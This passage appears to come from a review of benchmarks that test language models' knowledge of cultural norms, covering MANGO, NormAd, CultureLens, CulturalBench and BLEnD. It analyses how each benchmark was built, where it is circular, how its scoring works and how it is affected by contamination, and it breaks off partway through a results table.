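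MANGO names about 11,000 cultural groups, but many overlap. Grouping similar names, such as "Japan" and "Japanese culture", leaves 1,610 clusters.

A large cluster in CANDLE shows that many sentences on the web make the same claim, whereas one in MANGO shows that GPT-3.5 generated the same claim many times. MANGO's statement that tipping is uncommon in Japan has a frequency of 9, which indicates how readily the model produces it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody can trace such a statement to a source. Crowd workers still rated MANGO slightly above CANDLE on whether its statements represent cultural knowledge (1.53 against 1.42 out of 2), though about a fifth of the workers reported being unfamiliar with the cultures.

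*Multi-Cultural Norm Base* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2024) started from situations, each combining ten factors, including the culture, the place, the topic and the speakers' ages and relationship. ChatGPT labelled example combinations as plausible or implausible, and a smaller model trained on these and on human labels discarded implausible ones, such as a student and a professor chatting about everyday life in a police station. For each of the 28,804 remaining situations, ChatGPT wrote roughly five norms from templates such as "In X culture, it is good to do Y in situation Z". ChatGPT then judged whether each norm was correct, and the researchers kept those for which it gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.85.

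The result is 155,929 statements about American, British, Canadian, Indian, Afghan and Chinese culture. Raters from each society scored samples for correctness. Average scores were between 3.8 and 4.1 out of 5 for five of the cultures, but 3.16 for British culture. Pham and colleagues say in one place that each culture had one annotator and in another that five people scored each norm. If there was only one British rater, the low score may reflect that person's strictness. The researchers also found that ChatGPT often ignored details of the situation and wrote norms that were too general.

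### The circularity objection

A benchmark written by a language model tests agreement with that model. Suppose ChatGPT writes 1,000 norm assertions, of which 850 are true, and researchers label all of them true. ChatGPT would probably accept nearly all of them and score close to 100%. A person who knew every custom would reject the 150 false ones and score 85%. Another model could raise its score by making the same errors as ChatGPT.

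Omissions are a bigger problem because they can't be detected from the data. If ChatGPT can't describe a custom, the benchmark has no question about it, so no model loses points for the same gap. Customs are most likely to be missing for societies that people have written little about.

The objection applies less to CANDLE and CultureBank, since people wrote the underlying text and models only filtered and summarised it. In CultureAtlas, it applies to the false assertions, which a model wrote. It applies fully to the Multi-Cultural Norm Base. The verification step there helps little, because a model that writes a false norm will often still label it as true when checking.

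Experiments on other tasks confirm that models do better on tests they wrote themselves. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, then grade all three models' translations into English. Averaged over the four languages, each model ranked itself first, 0.26 to 0.55 ranks higher than the other two ranked it. When the models wrote the texts but an independent program graded the translations, the advantage fell to between 0.09 and 0.24 ranks. *Silencer* (2025) reports a similar bias in mathematics and language-understanding tests written by seven models.

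Neither experiment covered norms. When a model's own output also decides the gold labels, as in the Multi-Cultural Norm Base, the model has in effect graded the answers in advance. The smaller bias may therefore not be the better guide, even though a true-or-false benchmark needs no model to grade the answers. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the bias to repetitive texts, and they found the repetition to be worst in languages that the models write poorly. Norms for little-documented societies could be similarly repetitive if a model falls back on a few stock customs.

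### How far human checks help

One reply to the objection is that people check the statements. In practice they have checked only small samples:

| Collection | Size | Items people rated | Share | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANDLE | 60,000 | 500 (largest sample) | 0.8% | Plausible, familiar, distinctive |
| CultureBank (TikTok) | 11,754 | 200 | 1.7% | Well formed, findable online, meaningful |
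| MANGO | 167,396 | 300 | 0.2% | Cultural knowledge, free of stereotypes, clear |
| Multi-Cultural Norm Base | 155,929 | 1,200 | 0.8% | Correctness and four other qualities |

These ratings estimate how good a collection is, but they don't improve it, because the false statements outside the sample stay in. Only Pham and colleagues recruited raters from the societies concerned. Their method would answer half of the objection if local annotators checked every item in a test set and removed the false ones. This would be affordable for a few thousand items but not for 155,929.

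Even true statements may be useless for testing cultural knowledge if they aren't specific to a culture. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, had GPT-4o write chains of if-then statements about daily life in five countries, such as what people do before and after breakfast in Indonesia. Two native speakers per country judged samples. For England, they found 96.6% of the statements correct but only 40.0% specific to the country. For Egypt, with statements in Arabic, the figures were 82.8% and 13.4%. A benchmark made from all the correct statements would mostly describe things people do everywhere. Annotators can discard these along with the incorrect statements if they are instructed to.

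Annotators who only approve or reject the norms a language model generates can't fill in those it omits. To do that, they would have to add norms of their own, and the model would no longer be the only source.

### Training on generated norms

The other reply is that generated norms are for training models or adding to their prompts, and that the tests come from elsewhere. MANGO and the Multi-Cultural Norm Base mainly use them this way. In one MANGO example, GPT-3.5 continues a conversation in a Tokyo restaurant, where an American called John leaves 10,000 yen for a bill of 8,000. Without MANGO's statement about tipping in the prompt, the model has his Japanese friend thank him for the generous tip. With it, the friend explains that John needn't leave one. GPT-3.5 had generated that statement itself, so it had the knowledge but didn't use it until prompted. Crowd workers preferred the replies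 with added norms for all three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

Pham and colleagues trained Llama 3 on their norms and tested it on EtiCor, a collection of etiquette texts from five regions, where its F1 rose from 72.5 to 81.0. ChatGPT did not write EtiCor, so circularity can't explain the gain. Practice with the format may explain part of it, because the training included reversed norms for the model to reject, much like EtiCor's inappropriate statements. On NormBank, where a model must label a behaviour expected, okay or unexpected, the trained model's F1 was 30.8. Without this training it was far lower, at 9.7, but 30.8 is still roughly the score expected from random guessing if the three answers were equally common.

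In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use two models. The first reads a situation and states the norms that apply. The second, which they leave unchanged, uses those norms to answer the user. If a user asks about sunscreen for a trip, for example, the second model may also mention local expectations about clothing. The training data began with 610 norms from CultureAtlas and NormAd, a benchmark based on etiquette guides. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote situations in which someone is about to act, follows the norm or breaks it. The first model learned to state the norm in each case. Claude also reviewed the 1,290 examples, so any misconceptions it has could survive the review, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

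The system was tested on 483 questions from SafeWorld, an outside benchmark with its own reference norms. The share of replies with at least one point that matched the reference rose from 52.4% to 76.8%, as scored by a judge model from OpenAI. But an untrained version of the norm-writing model, with only three examples in its prompt, reached 74.1%. When two people scored replies to 50 of the questions, the untrained version got 75% and the trained version 73%, a difference well within the margin of error.

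The judge also rated the norms themselves on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model scored 0.065 higher than the untrained one on test situations that Claude had written, but only 0.015 higher on SafeWorld and 0.032 higher on CultureBank. Models usually gain most on tests that resemble their training data, so the pattern doesn't prove that Claude's beliefs inflated the first figure. Still, a developer who used only the Claude-written test would have overestimated the benefit of training.

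## Norms from etiquette guides, tested in described situations

Editors usually check etiquette guides, so the guides are a more careful source than travellers' comments or a language model's output. In *NORMAD*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) built the NormAd benchmark from one such guide to test whether models can apply a norm as well as recall it. Each item is therefore a short scene followed by a question about whether a character acted acceptably.

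### From guide to story

The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, whose etiquette pages for 75 countries cover basic manners, eating, visiting and gifts. For each country and topic, GPT-4 Turbo generated nine stories of up to five sentences from the guide's norms. A character follows a norm in three stories (labeled "yes"), breaks one in three ("no") and does neither in three ("neutral"). For each story, the model also generated a "rule of thumb" and a "value", a more abstract version of the rule. The instructions forbade place names, nationalities and any comment on the custom.

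For the neutral stories, Rao and colleagues wanted a norm that had no bearing on the story, so they took one from a different part of the Inglehart–Welzel map. This map sorts countries into eight groups, such as "Confucian" and "Protestant Europe", by their historical heritage and their answers to an international survey of values.

GPT-4 checked three times whether the stories fitted their rules, and the researchers regenerated those that didn't match their label, which left 2,726 stories. Two more checks removed 73 stories whose rule had the wrong relation to the guide's norms and 20 whose value was not an abstraction of the rule. Of the remaining 2,633 stories, 943 are labelled "yes", 875 "no" and 815 neutral, so always answering "yes" scores 36%.

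### One story with three kinds of context

Scroope, in *Egyptian Culture*, the guide's page on Egypt, advises guests to leave a little food on their plate, which symbolises abundance and compliments the host. GPT-4 turned this into a story about Michael, who has dinner at his friend Tom's house and makes sure that his plate is completely empty, to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The gold label is "no". A model sees the story with one of three kinds of context:

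| Context | What the prompt adds to the story | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Egypt | Knowledge of the custom |
| Country and value | Egypt; respect and appreciation for the host's effort | Knowledge of the custom |
| Rule | Leave a small amount of food to signify abundance and show appreciation | The ability to compare the story with the rule |

The value helps little here and may even mislead. Michael emptied his plate to show appreciation, so a reader who doesn't know the custom would think he acted in line with the value. When the prompt includes the rule, however, the model needs no knowledge of Egypt.

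As in Egypt, it is polite in northern Ethiopia to leave a little food, according to the Cultural Atlas' *Ethiopian Culture*, though this may differ in other regions. NormAd's labels cannot represent such variation, or the degrees of approval that graded survey ratings record.

### What people and models scored in 2024

Two graduate students who were shown the rule judged 480 stories and got 95.6% right. The models tested, all now long out of date, did worse with the rule. GPT-4 got 87.6%, Mistral-7B-Instruct 81.8% and Llama-2-70B chat 71.3%. The figure of below 82% for the best models in the paper's abstract excludes GPT-4, presumably because it had helped to write the stories. When given the country and the value instead of the rule, the best three models got between 59% and 63%, and when given only the country, between 51% and 56%.

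People got 91.6% right when given the country and the value, but that figure comes from only 36 stories. Three students each from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country, and the majority's answer counted. With so few stories, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The comparison also favours the students, because the models had to answer for all 75 countries. The students might do no better than the models on stories about other countries.

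Models did better on stories that follow a norm than on stories that break one, especially when they had little context. Rao and colleagues suspect that language models have a general tendency to agree. Another possible explanation is that many of the "yes" stories describe conduct that hardly anyone would object to. In one item for India, Alice offers Mark a plate of food with her right hand. A model with no information about India would correctly call this acceptable, but it would need information about the Egyptian custom to object to Michael's empty plate. Naming the country made little difference to GPT-4. Its average recall over the three labels was 0.44 with no context and 0.49 with the country, so it got most of its correct answers without being told where the story took place.

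Gifts were the hardest topic, since the norms often specify numbers, colours and wrapping. In one story, Anna brings her friend 11 roses, which follows the rule that the number should be odd but not 13. GPT-3.5 called the gift unacceptable even when shown the rule.

### The trouble with "neutral"

The neutral stories lowered the scores most. Even when shown the rule, the five best models recognised only 42% of them as neutral on average, compared with 98% for people. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) examined what this label measures in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*. They used a corrected release of NormAd with 2,615 stories, in which the benchmark's creators had replaced 219 of the neutral ones. The table shows results, in percentages, for three of the seven models they tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna are recent commercial models, while Mistral-7B is a small open-weight model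 from 2023.

| Model | Accuracy: rule | Accuracy: country and value | Accuracy: country | "No" stories recognised: country | Neutral stories recognised: country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8 | 71.5 | 65.3 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5 | 62.6 | 55.9 | 62.3 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 62.2 | 3.4 |

When the country was the only context given with each story, Gemini recognised none of the 797 neutral stories. The test's design largely explains this, because a story is neutral when it has nothing to do with the rule attached to it, and the prompt left that rule out. In one item set in Peru, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, while the attached rule says to dress neatly. Anyone told only that the scene took place in Peru would call the guest's behaviour acceptable, and the benchmark would mark that answer wrong.

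A model that never answers "neutral" can score at most 69.5%, the share of stories whose correct answer is "yes" or "no". Gemini's 65.3% is close to that limit and works out to 94% accuracy on those stories. The same calculation gives 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 79% for Mistral-7B. The 2024 models faced almost the same limit, so their scores of 51% to 56% when given only the country understate their accuracy on the "yes" and "no" stories.

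The prompt also offers "Neither" as an answer without defining it. When Singh and colleagues added a definition, the seven models' accuracy on the neutral stories rose by 33 percentage points when they were shown the rule, but by only 12 points when they were shown only the country. Their accuracy on the other stories fell by 13 and 6 points, respectively. People recognised most neutral stories when given the country and the value, perhaps because they could see that the value didn't fit the story. Nobody has tested people with the country alone.

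A neutral story can also describe a real breach of local manners. Guests in Egypt must take off their shoes before entering a home, as Scroope notes, and the same is true in many countries outside Egypt's group on the map. Suppose GPT-4 used a norm from one of those countries to write a story about a guest who keeps his shoes on, and the benchmark used it as a neutral story for Egypt. An Egyptian would answer "no" and lose the point. Taking norms from a distant group of countries makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because distant societies share many customs.

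The neutral stories also affect comparisons between regions. Rao and colleagues found that the best models of 2024 did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from the "African-Islamic" group, while weak models did badly everywhere. Singh and colleagues gave each label equal weight and calculated margins of error by resampling countries. Only the Confucian and Latin American groups came close to a clear difference. These results average five small models and two large ones, so they could miss a gap in the large ones, but NormAd no longer offers strong evidence of a Western advantage.

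### An Australian guide as the authority

NormAd's gold labels are only as accurate as the guide they come from, the Cultural Atlas. According to its *About* page, the Atlas is a joint project of the broadcaster SBS and two other Australian organisations, which began in 2016 and aims to improve relations between Australians and migrants. According to its *Our Process* page, researchers read about a country, interview members of that community in Australia and revise the text, which other community members and academics then review. This is far more checking than any of the mined or generated collections received.

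The guide's purpose still affects its content. The editors chose which countries to cover first by the size of their migrant populations in the 2016 Australian census, as the Cultural Atlas' *FAQ* explains, and most contributors live in Australia. If many migrants from a country belong to a religious minority there, the profile may give that religion extra attention. The Cultural Atlas also warns that people who left decades ago may see their old country differently from current residents. It adds that nobody should use the profiles to predict how an individual will behave, but a benchmark turns these general descriptions into right and wrong answers.

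The guide is written for Australians, so it probably focuses on customs that would surprise them. This helps a test of culture-specific norms by filtering out much of what people do everywhere. But the page about Egypt may omit a custom that Egypt shares with Australia, even if Japan doesn't share it.

Rao and colleagues checked NormAd's labels against the etiquette guide, but they didn't check the guide itself. They recruited 69 crowd workers from the United States, Mexico and India, and three of them judged each of 300 sampled items. The workers read the guide's norms first and were told that they needed no prior knowledge of the country. A majority endorsed 87% of the labels, which shows that GPT-4 mostly kept to the guide. Checking whether Egyptians really leave food on their plates would require asking Egyptians.

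### Choosing an answer and judging one

Two later benchmarks use the same guide, so their agreement with NormAd doesn't independently confirm that the norms are true. The guide is also a public website, so models may have been trained on it.

*CultureForest* (2026) has 5,378 questions about 53 countries, each based on three norms from the guide. GPT-4.1 wrote four options for each question, only one of which follows all three norms. All the large models scored above 90% when choosing among the options. When they had to judge each option separately as appropriate or not and get all four right, their scores fell to between 25% and 53%.

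*CultureForest* presents this as a sign that models are better at comparing options than at judging them one at a time. But some of the drop is expected from arithmetic, since a model that judges single options correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only 52% of the time. The multiple-choice format also helps an unsure model, which can pick the most cautious-looking option. Adding the three norms to the prompt improved the scores, so part of the difficulty was missing knowledge.

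In the benchmark's third setting, models write their own answers and a small trained model compares them with each norm. Violations were rare, at about 1% or less for nearly every model, but many answers didn't address the norm. For norms that allow no exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 70% of the time, broke the norm 0.4% of the time and otherwise did neither. An answer about dinner in Egypt would do neither if it gave sound advice, such as thanking the host, but didn't mention leaving some food on the plate.

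### What models do with a false norm

In NormAd's easiest setting, a model can score well by obeying whatever rule is in the prompt, even if it would also obey a false one. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models obey false rules, using CultureLens, a benchmark of 9,261 scenarios for 75 countries, the same number of countries as NormAd. DeepSeek-V4-Pro extracted the norms from the Cultural Atlas and wrote a scenario and a contradictory norm for each. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The correct norm is that people don't open gifts immediately, and the contradictory one is that they do.

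The researchers tested the open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. The models either chose between two options or wrote their own advice, which two judge models compared with the guide's norm. The judge models agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the three tested models, in percent.

| What the prompt adds to the scenario | Right option chosen | Own advice fits the guide |
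|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9–77.8 | 40.4–51.9 |
| Country | 75.6–87.3 | 58.2–74.5 |
| Correct norm | 85.6–97.8 | 76.0–82.4 |
| Country and correct norm | 93.4–98.3 | 92.6–95.5 |
| Country and contradictory norm | 29.1–44.0 | 16.2–42.9 |

The models chose the right option far more often than the 50% expected from guessing even when they weren't told the country, and naming it added only 6 to 11 points. When the models wrote their own advice, naming the country made a bigger difference, of 15 to 23 points. Written answers seem to be the better test of culture-specific norms, although a judge has to score them.

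Stating a norm that contradicted the real custom reduced the share of good advice by 32 to 47 points compared with giving the country alone. In the two-option test, the models did worse than guessing because they followed the false statement. To find out whether the models had lost their knowledge of the custom or ignored it, Arif and colleagues kept Llama and Gemma from using the norm's words while composing an answer. In scenarios that each model had answered correctly from the country alone, this raised Llama's share of good answers from 25.5% to 88.9% and Gemma's from 17.6% to 85.7%, so the models still knew the custom but the stated norm had overridden it.

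The models' answers depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false norm. In a smaller sample of scenarios, when the prompt plainly stated the norm, Llama, Gemma and Qwen gave good answers 18%, 15% and 48% of the time. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, all three fell to between 5% and 7.5%. When the user expressed doubt about it, they rose to 43%, 60% and 91%. This is a practical problem for systems that look up cultural information and add it to the prompt, because these models are least likely to reject a mistake when it comes from a source that looks authoritative.

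Training can change this behaviour. Arif and colleagues first trained the models on correct answers to prompts that named only the country. Their advice improved, but they became even more likely to follow a false norm, giving good answers only 4% to 15% of the time. Adding training examples that correct a false norm raised this to between 85% and 92%, and the models did equally well on eight countries that were not in the training data. However, when the prompt contained a correct norm, the trained models' share of good answers was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than the untrained models'.

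That drawback may be larger outside the benchmark, because "contradictory" means contrary to the guide, and the guide describes a country's dominant culture. If a user from southern Ethiopia mentions that guests there finish their plates, a model with this training might correct her based on a northern custom. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to resist false norms can dismiss people's accurate descriptions of their own community's customs. They also note that models larger than those they tested may resist false norms more often.

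### Norms in conversation

A model that helps a user write an email or plan a visit can give advice that leads the user to offend someone, or it can itself be rude to the user. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms between people from norms for how an AI system should behave. The Egyptian norm of leaving food on the plate applies only between people, since a chatbot doesn't eat. A Canadian norm against bringing up personal wealth or relationships uninvited applies both between people and to AI systems.

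The researchers tested norms from NormAd in four steps. A language model first wrote 40 prompts for each norm by combining four kinds of request, such as asking for a recommendation, with five types of situation, each with and without the country's name. The situations include ones where the user has already broken the norm, ones where the prompt is designed to lead the model to break one, and ones where the norm is irrelevant. The models being tested then replied. A judge model picked out the norms relevant to each prompt, and a second judge decided whether the reply violated them. The figures below are the percentage of violations.

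| Model (tested in 2025) | Between people, no country named | Between people, country named | AI's own conduct, no country named | AI's own conduct, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22 | 16 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

These rates are much higher than the 1% or less in *CultureForest*, probably because the prompts were often designed to provoke violations, so they don't show how often models give offence in ordinary use. The columns without a country are also hard to interpret, because a model that recommends finishing the plate, with no sign that the dinner is in Egypt, has given ordinary advice that happens to be wrong there. All three models had lower rates for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China and South Korea.

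The figures for the AI's own conduct are the less reliable of the two sets. NormAd's norms describe how people should treat each other, and people may expect different manners from a machine, such as more deference. Cheng and colleagues note that existing collections contain few norms for how machines should behave. They call their results a demonstration because no human experts had checked the judges' verdicts.

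### Whether a model can serve as the judge

*JuICE* (2026) tests how well models find the cultural errors that local people notice. Three models wrote 1,050 replies to everyday requests for stories, ideas and advice, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two models independently marked the cultural and linguistic errors in each reply. Native speakers then reviewed the marks, and an error counted only if every reviewer agreed. The result is 7,470 marked errors from a pool of 44 annotators.

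Some of the errors break no rule of conduct, so they would never appear in an etiquette guide. In a story set in Indonesia, a city smells pleasantly of jasmine, but Indonesian readers associate the smell with funerals and ceremonies. In a story set in Bangladesh, the characters meet at a coffee shop, where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall.

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.51, with a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.55. GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.44. The scores for Gemini and GPT may be too high, since earlier versions of both had helped to mark the errors. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found. Some misses are to be expected, because two native speakers will also each miss some errors that the other finds.

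The six best judges caught between 38% and 69% of plain factual mistakes about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of cases where a reply left out essential context. Adding definitions and examples of each type of error to the prompt raised Gemma-4-31B's F1 from 0.43 to 0.44.

The judges in CultureLens and Cultural Compass have an easier task, because their prompts include the norms to check. Their scores can be fairly accurate for those norms without reflecting any other errors in a reply. In an example from *JuICE*, a model told a user that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. A judge accepted the reply as consistent with a norm from CultureBank, that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet. The Korean annotators marked it as an error, because they knew of no such desserts.

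## Questions written and answered by people from each society

In several benchmarks, which together cover dozens of societies, annotators from each society write the questions, supply the answers or do both. The gold label then depends on a handful of people, usually five, rather than on an encyclopedia, a guide or a language model.

### CulturalBench: questions meant to defeat a model

For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked people to create questions about their own culture that a language model would get wrong. Each person described a situation from daily life, a model drafted a multiple-choice question from it, and the person revised the question until the model answered it wrong. Five local annotators then answered the question, marking every option they thought was right. The question stayed in the benchmark only if at least four agreed. The benchmark has 1,696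 questions about 45 regions, including Bangladesh, Zimbabwe and Peru, on 17 topics such as food and greetings.

The benchmark has two formats. In the Easy format, a model picks one of four options, so random guessing scores 25%. In the Hard format, it judges each of the four options true or false and gets credit only if all four judgments are right, so random guessing scores 6.25%. The best scores at the time were 89.6% on Easy and 61.5% on Hard, while people scored 92.4%. GPT-4o was well ahead of the other models. It even beat the French company Mistral's models on European culture and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models on Chinese culture.

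Much of the 28-point drop between the formats could come from the scoring rule, as with the similar drop in *CultureForest*, so it does not prove that models choose well but know little. If a model gets each verdict right 88.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right 61% of the time. A model could therefore judge single options about as reliably as it picks answers on Easy and still score 61% on Hard.

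Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that accepts a wrong option will often reject the right one too, and if every failure had this form, a Hard score of 61.5% would mean that 81% of single verdicts were right. Where one option in four is true, a program that always answers "false" gets 75% of the verdicts right but scores zero on Hard, so the 81% would need careful interpretation. The chance level of 6.25% is also a little low, because a guesser who answers "true" a quarter of the time would get all four verdicts right on 10.5% of such questions.

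A program can score 40.4% on the Easy format, well above chance, just by matching the options to the country's name. For example, if a question mentions China and one option mentions chopsticks, it can pair the two without understanding the question.

The shortcut matters more for models with low scores. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest blindly, a score of 89.6% implies that it knows 86% of the answers. If the shortcut lets it guess correctly 40.4% of the time, the same score implies that it knows 83%. For a model that scores 50%, the estimate falls from 33% to 16%.

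Models did worse on questions with several right answers, and Chiu and colleagues report that they tended to settle on one. Their example is a question about which utensils Chinese people usually use. A model that picks only chopsticks gives the stereotypical answer and leaves out the soup spoon. Such questions are a good test of whether a model has detailed knowledge of a custom, and they work better when the model judges each option true or false than when it chooses a single option.

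The human score of 92.4% is harder to interpret, because the agreement filter may have raised it. If the score measures how often the same five annotators matched the majority, it could not be below 80%, because the filter removed every question on which fewer than four of them agreed. A score of 92.4% would then mean that all five agreed on about 62% of the remaining questions.

The filter can raise the annotators' score considerably. Suppose each annotator picks the most popular answer 70% of the time. The filter would discard nearly half of the questions, and the annotators would score 86% on the rest. A new group of local people would still score about 70% on those questions, because part of the annotators' agreement was luck. The writers also revised questions until a model failed, which lowers the scores of that model and similar models. Both steps widen the gap between people's scores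 and models' scores.

Each region also has only 38 questions on average. If a model gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so a ranking of individual countries would be unreliable.

### BLEnD: the same questions everywhere

In *BLEND*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions the same questions. At least two native speakers from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sport, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country, then turned the rest into 500 templates, such as one about common snacks for preschool children. They filled in the country names and translated the templates into 12 local languages besides English, which produced 15,000 short-answer questions. Most of the published examples are about what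 people usually do or eat, and few are about what they ought to do.

Five people from each place answered every question in their own words, each giving at most three answers. They had to have lived there for more than half their lives, though the researchers could not fully meet this condition for North Korea. If someone didn't know the answer, the researchers asked another person, until they had five valid answers or more than five people had said they didn't know.

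On average, 3.16 of the five people who answered each BLEnD question gave the most common answer. CulturalBench would reject a question with so little agreement, though people agree less when they answer in their own words than when they choose from a list. BLEnD keeps such questions and accepts any answer that at least one of the five gave. For example, CulturalBench would probably reject a question about when people in Shanghai start giving red envelopes, but BLEnD could accept both "after marrying" and "with the first job".

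This rule makes questions that divided the annotators easier, because more answers count as correct. A program strips accents and word endings, then looks for the model's answer on the list. It rejects correct answers in words that no annotator used, which makes all questions harder.

A local person wouldn't score 100% either. Suppose three of five annotators give the same answer and the other two each give a unique answer. A standard estimate of the chance that a sixth local person would give a new answer is the share of answers that occurred only once, here 40%. If that person gave one answer, they would score about 60% on such questions.

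In 2024, 16 models questioned in the local language scored an average of 79% for the United States, 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 42% for North Korea, 21% for northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. These scores reflect both knowledge of a society and skill in its language, and many models of the time wrote poor Amharic. But GPT-4 scored 32 points lower for North Korea than for South Korea, although the two countries share a language.

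Some models had an advantage on questions about their home region. Qwen1.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest score on questions in Chinese about China, and the South Korean model HyperCLOVA X beat GPT-4 on questions about North Korea. Chiu and colleagues found no such advantage for models from the local companies they mention. The two benchmarks tested different models in different formats, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

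Shared templates allow direct comparisons between countries, but some don't make sense everywhere. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* that BLEnD includes questions about the main Thanksgiving dish and Halloween celebrations in northern Nigeria, although neither holiday exists there. Annotators could answer that a question did not apply. Inapplicable questions may partly explain why northern Nigeria had the most "I don't know" responses, at 1.9 per question compared with 0.4 in South Korea. The templates also leave out anything found in only one country, so BLEnD can't test some of the most distinctive customs.

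### The 2026 competition

In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD and used it to run a competition in SemEval, a regular series of language-processing contests. They added 17 combinations of language and place, including Morocco, Ireland, the Basque Country, Japan and Sri Lanka. Native speakers translated or adapted the existing questions, and five local people answered them without using search engines or language models. Sixty-two teams submitted systems, and the rules forbade training on the benchmark.

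The baseline, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt, averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer questions, with scores from 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic to 85.2% for Singapore in English. The top-ranked team also averaged 59.5%, using the newer GPT-5.2-chat and adding passages about the region from a knowledge base. The next team scored 55.1%.

A newer model with extra information may have done no better partly because the scoring rule lowers every system's score. The GUIR team had people check its Persian answers about Iran, and the reviewers scored them 18 percentage points higher than the matching program did. Persian words take many forms, so the error may be smaller in other languages. Matching can't explain all the low scores, because on questions in Tamil, GPT-4.1 got 65.2% for Singapore but 38.6% for Sri Lanka.

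The second track used multiple-choice questions in English. The correct option was the answer most local annotators had given, and the three distractors were answers from other countries. Native speakers checked that only one option was correct. GUIR won with an average of 94.8% on the new data. Its system used GPT-5-mini, took a vote across versions of the same question for different places, and had three copies of the model debate the cases that were still in doubt. GPT-4.1 alone got 92.7%. The table compares GPT-4.1's scores on the two tracks, in percent.

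| Society | Short answer, local language | Short answer, English | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 31.2 | 43.4 | 84.9 |
| Ireland | 41.0 | 60.0 | 91.1 |
| Ecuador | 53.2 | 61.2 | 99.2 |
| Bulgaria | 60.2 | 57.0 | 99.2 |
| Japan | 66.4 | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| France | 78.6 | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| Australia | (English) | 72.0 | 90.3 |

The two tracks rank the societies differently. In English, GPT-4.1 was 11 points better on Australia than on Ecuador when it had to produce an answer, but 9 points worse when it had to choose one. The distractors could explain this. In the original data, the United States and the United Kingdom were among the pairs with the most similar answers, and Australia's answers may resemble both. An American answer would then be a difficult distractor in a question about Australia, while three answers from distant countries would be easy to rule out in a question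 about Ecuador.

A model can thus do well by recognising where the wrong answers come from. If it can identify one option as Korean, another as Greek and a third as Ethiopian, it can infer that the remaining option is Ecuadorian, even if it has never encountered the custom. This knowledge is useful, but it doesn't help a user who asks what to bring to a dinner in Quito without listing options. Another team found that the order of the options also affected its results.

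The competition also showed that high scores on the 2024 version of BLEnD, which had been public for two years, are no longer good evidence of cultural knowledge. On the old questions, the winner of the short-answer track scored 100% for China in Chinese and 97.8% for Ethiopia in Amharic, compared with 74.2% and 35.4% for GPT-4.1. BLEnD's annotators disagreed with each other so often that they could hardly reach such scores themselves. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that the developers of Gemini and GPT-5 had trained models on the published answers, and they based the official results on the new data. The winning system also retrieved text from a knowledge base, so it could have found the answers there.

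### Steering people towards what models don't know

CulturalBench's question writers had to find a model's weaknesses by trial and error. *Culture Cartography* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that points them out. GPT-3.5 suggests questions about a topic and several answers to each, then estimates the probability that each answer is correct. The tool highlights answers with a probability of 0.4 or below. The annotator can edit, delete or replace any question or answer, and the model's next suggestions build on these changes, so the questions and answers form a tree.

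In one example, the model generates a question about Christmas gifts in Indonesia. The annotator, who is Muslim like most people on Java, changes it to a question about Javanese gifts at Eid al-Fitr, the feast at the end of Ramadan. The answers then include envelopes of money, usually new banknotes, that elders give to children and younger relatives. With a fixed list of questions, she would have had to answer the one about Christmas.

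The researchers recruited 19 Indonesians from 13 ethnolinguistic groups and nine Nigerians from seven, and paid them $20 an hour plus a bonus that grew with the amount of text they changed. To see whether the tool made a difference, the researchers compared three sets of answers: GPT-3.5 suggestions that annotators had rated highly, answers annotators added to fixed questions about norms, and answers annotators wrote while steering the tool.

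Each model had to list 100 answers to a question, and GPT-4o judged whether the list contained the annotator's answer. One of the researchers checked a sample of these judgments and agreed with 85% of them (kappa 0.66). For each of three of the seven models, the table gives the percentage of annotators' answers that appeared in the model's lists.

| Model and country | Model's suggestions, approved by people | People's answers to fixed questions | People's answers while steering |
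|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, Indonesia | 100 | 91 | 85 |
| DeepSeek R1, Nigeria | 98 | 92 | 82 |
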